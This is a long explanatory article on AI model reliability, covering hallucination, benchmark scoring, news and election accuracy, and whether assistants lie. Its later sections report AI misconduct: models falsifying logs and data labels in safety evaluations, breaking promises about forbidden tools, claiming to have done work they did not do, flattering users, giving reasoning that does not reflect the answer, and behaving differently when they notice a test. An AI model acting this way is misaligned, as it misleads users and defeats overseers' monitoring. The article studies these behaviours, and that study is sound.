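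Sometimes a different model answers because of the user's plan, a usage limit or automatic routing. The gap between Astra and Sol on the engineering problems shows how much this can matter. Two colleagues on different plans could both say they asked GPT-6, but one could get a correct solution every time while the other got one only on some attempts.

### When users say a model has got worse

Users regularly claim that an assistant has got worse, and in at least two well-documented cases they were right. In August 2025, people began to complain about Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect after 29 August. Another bug affected some replies from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 for about ten days.

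Anthropic eventually found three bugs. One of them sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The misrouting began at 0.8% of requests and at some point affected about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to a summary of the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one person could have problems all week while a colleague noticed none.

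Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
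- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, including a limit of 100 words for most final replies. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic's own tests and its employees' use of the product did not reproduce the problems. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and the company took more than a week to find its cause. In those weeks, users had better evidence of the problems than the people who told them nothing was wrong.

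In both accounts, Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Taken literally, the denial is consistent with what happened in March, because the model itself stayed the same. But Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed, and most users kept the new default. Users who noticed that the product had become less capable were right.

But not every such complaint is correct. Suppose ChatGPT fails at one request in ten, at random, and never changes. The chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 1,000. If each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sent three requests, 1.2 million people would see nothing but failures that week, and many of them would conclude that OpenAI had broken something. For much the same reason, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports in March from ordinary complaints.

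Even careful testers can't always tell why a model's answers change. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Claude Opus 5 scored between 23 and 29 out of 30 in three runs, then only 12 about a day later. The researchers had changed neither the prompts nor the software, and the reported model name was the same. Two other Claude models scored about as well as before. Anthropic may have changed something, or Opus 5's scores may vary more than the first three runs showed.

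### When variation matters

Variation helps someone drafting a birthday speech, who can ask for three versions and keep the best. When answers to a factual question vary, it is a warning that some of them may be wrong. Variation can do the most damage in repeated decisions. A manager who asks an assistant to score job applications one at a time may reject a candidate who would have passed on another run. A company that asks every month for its customers' top five complaints may see three new ones and start a project to address them, even though only the way the model groups the complaints has changed.

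Bagal and colleagues propose sorting every comment into fixed categories before anyone asks a question. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, this reduced the turnover of themes from 0.77 to 0.10. The 0.77 came from runs in which the model was already told to use consistent labels, so that instruction alone was not enough. The researchers were testing a production system of the kind they advocate, and they measured only whether the answers were stable, not whether they were right. A chat user can do something similar by choosing a list of categories first and pasting it into every later request.

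Asking several times is also an easy way to look for errors, but it finds only some of them. On the 719 hypotheses, GPT-5 mini was right in 84% of the cases where it gave the same answer ten times (72.9% out of 86.8%). When its answers varied, they were right only about 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Disagreement was therefore a very good reason to distrust an answer, but complete agreement raised the chance that it was right only from 80% overall to 84%.

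Taking the majority answer would not have corrected most of the model's errors either. About 70% of its wrong answers (13.9 out of 20 percentage points) came from hypotheses that it got wrong every time. A majority vote removes errors caused by the random choice of tokens, but not those caused by what the model learned in training.

Agents show the same pattern. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was right 86.5% of the time on tasks where it behaved consistently over repeated runs and 41.2% of the time on tasks where it didn't. For GPT-5, the figures were 85.9% and 53.1%. Part of the gap exists because hard tasks cause both inconsistency and errors. Once the researchers took difficulty into account, the link between consistency and accuracy was weak for GPT-5 and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

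Repeating a request helps most when the user can recognise a good answer. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of the 25 engineering problems in at least one of three attempts, so a user who could quickly test each solution would have ended up with working solutions to nearly all of them. Without such a test, the user would have had conflicting solutions to some problems and no way to choose between them. Someone who wants to know whether a museum opens on Mondays will find out faster from its website than by asking the assistant a third time.

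## Why do assistants state false things with confidence?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes for the errors that models pick up in training. Learning from text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its lead author's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

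### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from anything else about them, so a model can reliably give the date only if it appeared in that text.

Kalai and colleagues prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz that mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of false statements among those the model produces then has a lower limit:

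error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the quiz it gets wrong) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The second term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and the first stage of training tends to keep it small. A model with no information about someone's birthday gets half the quiz wrong by chance. The formula then implies that nearly every birthday the model produces is false, as one would expect if it picked dates at random.

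To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, the researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear on the list only once. Turing's method gives a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections from this minimum, which come to about two percentage points for birthdays and 100 million training examples if δ is negligible.

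This is why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but may invent a local official's. Errors have other causes too. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, answering two or three, although the prompt contained the word. Counting letters is hard for models because they process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out in its working and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, but the theorem would hold even if every sentence in that text were true.

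The theorem's limit applies to a network whose probabilities still match those of the training text. The second stage of training can change those probabilities and teach the network to withhold answers, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

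### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10% sure of a date gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting its doubt. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess has an expected score of

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

and abstaining is far better. With that penalty, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. For any threshold *t*, the matching penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

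Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its marking scheme could still rank a fair answer containing a hallucination above "I don't know". Right-or-wrong marking also favours precise answers. A model that only has grounds for saying "sometime in autumn" can earn the point only by guessing a date, such as "30 September". Training a model to score well on such tests therefore tends to produce one that gives specific answers whether or not it knows them.

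The researchers argue that separate hallucination tests won't remove the reward for guessing, because a cautious model would still score lower than a guessing one on all the other tests. They want the main tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to match.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, offer some evidence of an effect. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were close to its accuracy before the second stage of training and further from it afterwards. But that stage also rewards replies that human raters prefer. If raters prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, models would learn to bluff even if every test were marked differently.

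### Whether models can tell what they don't know

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. The researchers gave ten small models from five families a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering before it wrote anything. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the leaning was stronger for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Some parts of each network built up a tendency to answer, and later parts counteracted it too weakly.

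This fits the second half of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, since a model that has learned to guess could show this mixture of internal doubt and outward confidence. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the tests. A small add-on that read the internal signals made the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. But a model may be worse at noticing that it doesn't know an obscure fact, such as a particular person's birthday, than at noticing that nobody can answer a question.

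Simply rewarding a model for abstaining has a drawback. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a small Qwen model on questions from medical entrance exams. The model received 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know".

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, must answer | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
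| Original, may abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with a reward for abstaining | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Compared with the version that had to answer, the trained model gave about 22 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also almost 20 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net score rises only from 35 to 38. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the score rises from −30 to 17. These figures are rough because the test set had only around 100 questions. With the same reward, an even smaller model learned to say "I don't know" to everything. On open-ended mathematics problems, a milder scheme failed to teach that smaller model to abstain, because it almost never abstained and so almost never received the reward for doing so.

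*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate checker to decide which of the model's answers to show. Training the model brought no consistent gain. On a set of trivia questions, the checker showed 30.9% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on the model's own confidence showed 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. But on a second set of questions, the checker scored worse than showing no answers, because what it had learned about one kind of question didn't carry over to the other.

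### What the strongest models know without looking it up

Large commercial models are now much better at this than the small ones in these experiments. The evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company kept those that were hard for leading models. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

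The models have no web search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Users rarely give a chat assistant such instructions, so it may guess more readily in ordinary use.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

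hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

A model that answers nearly every question correctly but guesses at the rest can give few wrong answers overall and still have a very high rate of wrong answers among the questions it fails to get right. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 22% of all questions wrong, which is about 70% of those it failed to get right.

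Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of only 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave more correct answers, but Carbon was much better at holding back when it didn't have one. Of the firm answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, about 93% of Carbon's were right, against 76% of Fable's. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who can check every answer in seconds might still prefer Fable.

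As with the medical questions, caution alone doesn't make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the progress. These are hard questions for specialists, and a model that gets 22% of them wrong will make far fewer mistakes on easier topics such as capital cities.

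### News answers with web search

Most people now use assistants that can search the web, so tests without search don't show how often people receive false answers. The largest test of assistants with search is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, which covers the news and gives results for 2,709 replies. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, all EBU members, put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an assistant built around search, in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated the replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

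| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of replies. The 45% figure also includes replies with missing sources or too little context. Gemini's sourcing problems raise that figure considerably, since the other three assistants average about 34%.

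The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Most users don't do this, and it creates extra opportunities for sourcing errors. The broadcasters had a stake in the results, because they were judging how technology companies treat their work and they want more control over its use. Still, the most common kind of problem was that a linked article didn't contain the claim, which is fairly easy to check.

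Results depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, where reports kept changing.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone. Search gave them material for an answer to nearly every question, even when the available reports on a story were confused.

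Later tests of news answers still found many errors. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) described a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also counted 90% as failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that standard is too broad to show how often the answers were false.

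### Answers about voting

Voting rules are a good test of search because they are public, specific and often new. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, using questions from Google's suggestions of popular searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the error was serious and could lead someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

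Across all topics, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In a comparison covering three states, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

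The study's release names products but not the models or settings behind them, so the result for Claude may not hold for every version that people use. The result is surprising because, in a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concluded that Claude consistently directs users to current information. But the test measured how often the models searched, and a model can find last year's deadline in a search and repeat it.

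Other tests before the same elections used harder tasks or counted more things as failures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. A complete guide needs dozens of correct names, so it has many more chances for error than an answer about a deadline.

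### How search helps and how it fails

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) points out that current facts, such as who is on the ballot, have to come from pages that the model searches for, skims and chooses. Search also helps with old but obscure facts, because a birthday that appeared once in the training text may be easy to find online. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. But the model can still make mistakes when it searches for pages, skims them or chooses which to use.

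An assistant that searches the web may choose an unreliable page. Many of the false statements in the voter guides came from inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with the help of AI. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes how Google's search feature told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. *AI and Elections*, by the democracy group States United, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI answered voters' questions more accurately than before, but that their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Michael Pomante, a researcher at the group, said in its announcement of the study that AI platforms often rely on crowdsourced websites rather than authoritative sources.

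An assistant may also misread a good page or fail to recognize what kind of page it is. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of Radio France's own comedy segments and presented its jokes as fact. It also added words to a quotation from the programme. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information in its reply.

That last fault, a citation that doesn't support the claim, may be the most misleading, because a link makes a statement look checked. After ChatGPT gained web search, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it to identify the sources of 200 quotations. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that it was confidently wrong in 146 cases (73%). In a 2025 follow-up, AI search tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. Tracing a quotation is harder than the average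 request, and these products have changed since. But the later broadcasters' study, which used ordinary questions, still found significant sourcing problems in almost a third of replies. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists faults including invented links and false claims about whether a source is available.

Search also depends on the model's existing knowledge. Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to understand an acronym or technical term to search for it efficiently. When a search finds nothing conclusive, the model must still either guess or say it doesn't know. If plain marking has trained it to guess, a few loosely related pages may only make the guess more convincing.

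### Fewer errors, but harder ones to notice

Assistants have become more accurate since the first years of ChatGPT, although no single test covers the whole period. In early 2024, experts and election officials judged more than half of chatbots' answers to voters' questions inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (2024). The October 2026 figure of 13.9% is much lower, though it comes from different questions and a different way of judging. The BBC's two rounds of tests are a closer comparison. The share of replies with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in its second, that summer.

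One count of false news claims rose instead. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies to NewsGuard's news prompts, up from 18% a year earlier. Such a rise can happen without any loss of knowledge in the models. If assistants stop declining difficult questions, as those in the BBC's tests largely did, they give more right answers and more wrong ones.

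As errors become rarer, people have less reason to check. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 20% of its replies, and its user checks four out of five replies and catches every error in those. The user then misses errors in 4% of all replies. If the assistant improves until only 5% of its replies are wrong, but the user relaxes and checks only one in ten, 4.5% of all replies contain an unnoticed error. The assistant makes a quarter as many errors, yet the user believes slightly more false statements. Checking every reply would prevent this, but would take time that the assistant was supposed to save.

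Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

The errors that remain are also hard to recognise. Models are most reliable on facts that appear often in their training text, which users are also most likely to know. They make more mistakes on rare facts, where the user has nothing to check the answer against. A first-time visitor to Lisbon would notice if an assistant put the city in Spain, but not if it gave the wrong closing day for a small museum, and the assistant may state both in the same tone.

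## When an assistant says something untrue, is it lying?

A lie, as most people use the word, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A tourist office clerk who sends a visitor to a closed museum has made a mistake if he misread the opening hours, but has lied if he knew it was closed and just wanted the visitor to leave. Calling an assistant a liar therefore implies that the model behind it has something like beliefs and intentions.

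### Belief and intent in a model

Zhan, Xu and colleagues argue in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that language models do not deceive deliberately. In their account, deliberate deception means getting someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false, for the sake of a further goal, and this requires an idea of what the other person is thinking. They call ChatGPT a "bullshit" machine, using philosophers' term for talk produced without regard to whether it is true. They describe its effect on users as "banal deception". Because the program is fluent, people are inclined to treat it as a knowledgeable person, and they come to believe false things even though the program did not plan this.

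The argument about belief is weaker than it looks. In experiments on abstention, Nguyen and colleagues found internal signals that partly separate questions a model can answer from questions nobody can. A reasoning model's working offers further evidence. If the working records that a search failed, and the reply then describes what the search found, we can fairly call what the working contains a "belief" as shorthand, whether or not the model is conscious.

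A similar test for intent is whether the false statement becomes more common when it serves a goal. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes staged tasks in which GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. In one test, it falsified logs 3.4% of the time when its instructions stated the goal mildly, and more often when it was told that nothing else mattered. A falsehood that becomes more common as the stakes rise is much closer to a lie than an invented birthday is.

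Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as strong evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

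Some people also call it lying when assistants say untrue things in everyday use. The blogger thezvi, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, complains that o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in spring 2025, just says things, many of them untrue even on a loose reading. One user quoted there accuses o3 of trying to sneak fabricated information into his email drafts. "Sneak" implies an intent that the drafts don't establish, because a model that merely fills gaps with plausible text would write the same email. A better argument for calling it lying is that when assistants misreport their work, they tend to make it look better than it is, whereas a careless worker would sometimes report a finished job as unfinished. But training can produce that bias without the model having anything like a plan.

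OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, regardless of intent. This can be tested, but it isn't what people ordinarily mean by lying. OpenAI has even counted needless requests for confirmation as deceptive. Its published "deception rates" are therefore not rates of lying, and they combine several kinds of behaviour that are worth keeping apart.

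### Honest errors

Many untruths are mistakes that nothing in the model's working contradicts. Zhan and colleagues interviewed someone who had asked ChatGPT for the current thought leaders in marketing and received a list that mixed real and invented people. Models make such errors because some facts follow no pattern and tests reward guessing.

How often assistants say something untrue depends heavily on whether they can search the web. Without web access, GPT-5's reasoning version answered 40% of questions wrong and 55% right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing, fewer than 1% of the claims made by GPT-5.2's reasoning version were wrong in each of five areas, including tax, law and news. Those claims were checked by another AI model and came from answers to prompts typical of real conversations, which are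 easier than SimpleQA.

Some invented answers are less innocent than they seem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore reported about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed falsely in 11% of cases, or about a fifth of the replies that contained no hallucination. Confessions were much more common when the model had hallucinated, which suggests that it often had some grounds for doubt that it left out of its original reply. But no such method can reveal an error that the model has no way of recognising.

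### Work the assistant did not do

Users are most likely to feel lied to when an assistant falsely claims to have done something. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version of o3 that could not run code. A user asked it for a large prime number, and o3 gave a number and said it had run a program to test it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 said it had made a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on its own MacBook.

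An assistant's error about whether a number is prime can be honest. A claim to have run a program on a laptop is much harder to see as honest, since the conversation contained no sign of a program being run. Still, the training text contains many examples of programmers writing "I ran this on my laptop", so a model that imitates such text can produce the sentence without representing it as false.

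OpenAI measures this behaviour by giving a model a task it can't do and checking whether it admits that. The first two columns below come from tests published in August 2025 and the last two from December. The tests may have changed in between. All four columns show reasoning models.

| Share of replies judged deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
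| Coding task is impossible | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Image is missing (August test) | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Image is missing, free answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Image is missing, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |

When someone asked o3 about a picture that wasn't there, it nearly always described or interpreted the picture anyway. OpenAI's explanation for such behaviour is that a model in training can earn a high reward by tricking a fallible grader. The same incentive makes models guess on tests. If the grader accepts even some false claims of success, and scores the ones it catches no lower than honest admissions of failure, then false claims earn more reward on average and training makes them more common, although nobody wanted that. To prevent this, the developer can penalise the false claims that are caught or reward honest admissions.

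OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing parts, and rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't do what was asked. The rate of false claims fell sharply, but some of the gains didn't last. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images far more often than GPT-5.1, especially when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. The model followed the format even though it left no room to say that there was no image. A user who asks for only a number may therefore be causing the false answer.

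The rise in coding deception is less worrying. Part of it came from tasks that didn't match the code the model had been given. GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing software from scratch. OpenAI describes this as arguably benign, because the model tried to do the work instead of falsely claiming success.

The GPT-6 models do much better. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and was ten times as likely to omit that its search tool was unavailable. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Luna misrepresented its coding work more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna and failed to mention the missing search tool nearly three times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest replies and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such replies in its apps, so these ratios don't measure how often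 users will encounter the problem. They do suggest that people on ChatGPT's free plan, who still had GPT-5.6 Luna in late November, were missing an improvement.

A newer model can also be worse. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what it was authorised to do and one on reporting its own actions. Misreporting matters more when a model works with less supervision, because people then rely more on its account of what it did.

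### Invented explanations

An assistant can also give a false account of how it reached a correct answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

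Claude learned to add from examples and to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its computation. Human raters can't see the computation, so they can only reward an explanation for being clear and convincing. Claude's false account of how it adds is therefore more like an honest mistake than a lie, similar to the mistakes people often make about how they reached a decision.

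A reasoning model's written reasoning is supposed to be better evidence of how it reached its answer, but it can also leave out things that influenced the answer. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra can answer a question correctly while its written working is about something else. OpenAI asked it who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its working described sunlight on a wooden desk, yet its answer was correct. When the working was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about what to write there 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who opens the "thinking" panel to check an answer may therefore be reading text that had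 little to do with producing it.

### Agreement against the evidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the evidence points the other way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon found that it praised their bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and grievances. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the signals that limited sycophancy.

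People tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. A model that has learned that praise earns a thumbs-up will praise a user's business plan more often, even if it listed three reasons the plan will fail while working out its reply. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions of the version that stayed in use, but notes that such instructions have a more limited effect than further training. Adding "be brutally honest" to a request will probably have a limited effect as well.

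OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o on the free plan and 75% less often on paid plans. OpenAI gave only relative figures for the tests with real users, so they don't show how many replies are still sycophantic.

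Sycophancy also makes models drop correct answers when users object. Stanford researchers tested this in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on mathematics and medical questions. Objections led the models to a wrong answer in about 15% of cases and to a right one in about 44%. Because the models changed their answers after both good and bad objections, users could infer very little from an apology and a new answer about which answer was correct.

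An assistant that changes its answer when a user objects isn't always being dishonest. If the user says "I live next door and it's closed on Mondays", that is evidence, and the assistant should take it into account. But if the user offers no evidence and only asks "Are you sure?", and the assistant abandons an answer that its working supports, the new answer comes close to the ordinary definition of a lie, though it is more like a polite lie than a fraud.

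### Deception in ordinary conversations

Most of the tests above were designed to trap the model. To find out how often deception happens in normal use, OpenAI had an AI monitor read the hidden reasoning behind a large sample of ChatGPT replies. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. A later measurement gave 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates are for reasoning models, and OpenAI warns that models that don't write out their reasoning may have similar problems that are harder to study.

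The rates combine very different behaviors, some of them minor. The monitor's categories include lying about what a tool returned, fabricating facts or citations, expressing more confidence than the reasoning supports, and claiming to work in the background when it isn't. On a set of examples collected by OpenAI, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If it did equally well on real conversations, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out in the rates.

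By April 2026 the trend was less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of deception were more common than with the previous model and others were less common. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused some false alarms.

This kind of monitoring works only if the model's reasoning shows what it is doing, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. If a future model has a lower rate, it could be deceiving less, or its deception could be harder to detect from its reasoning. GPT-6's improvement on the coding and search tests doesn't have this problem, because those tests measure what the model finally tells the user. OpenAI measured all these rates on its own models, so they can't show whether ChatGPT is more honest than Claude or Gemini.

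### What users call it

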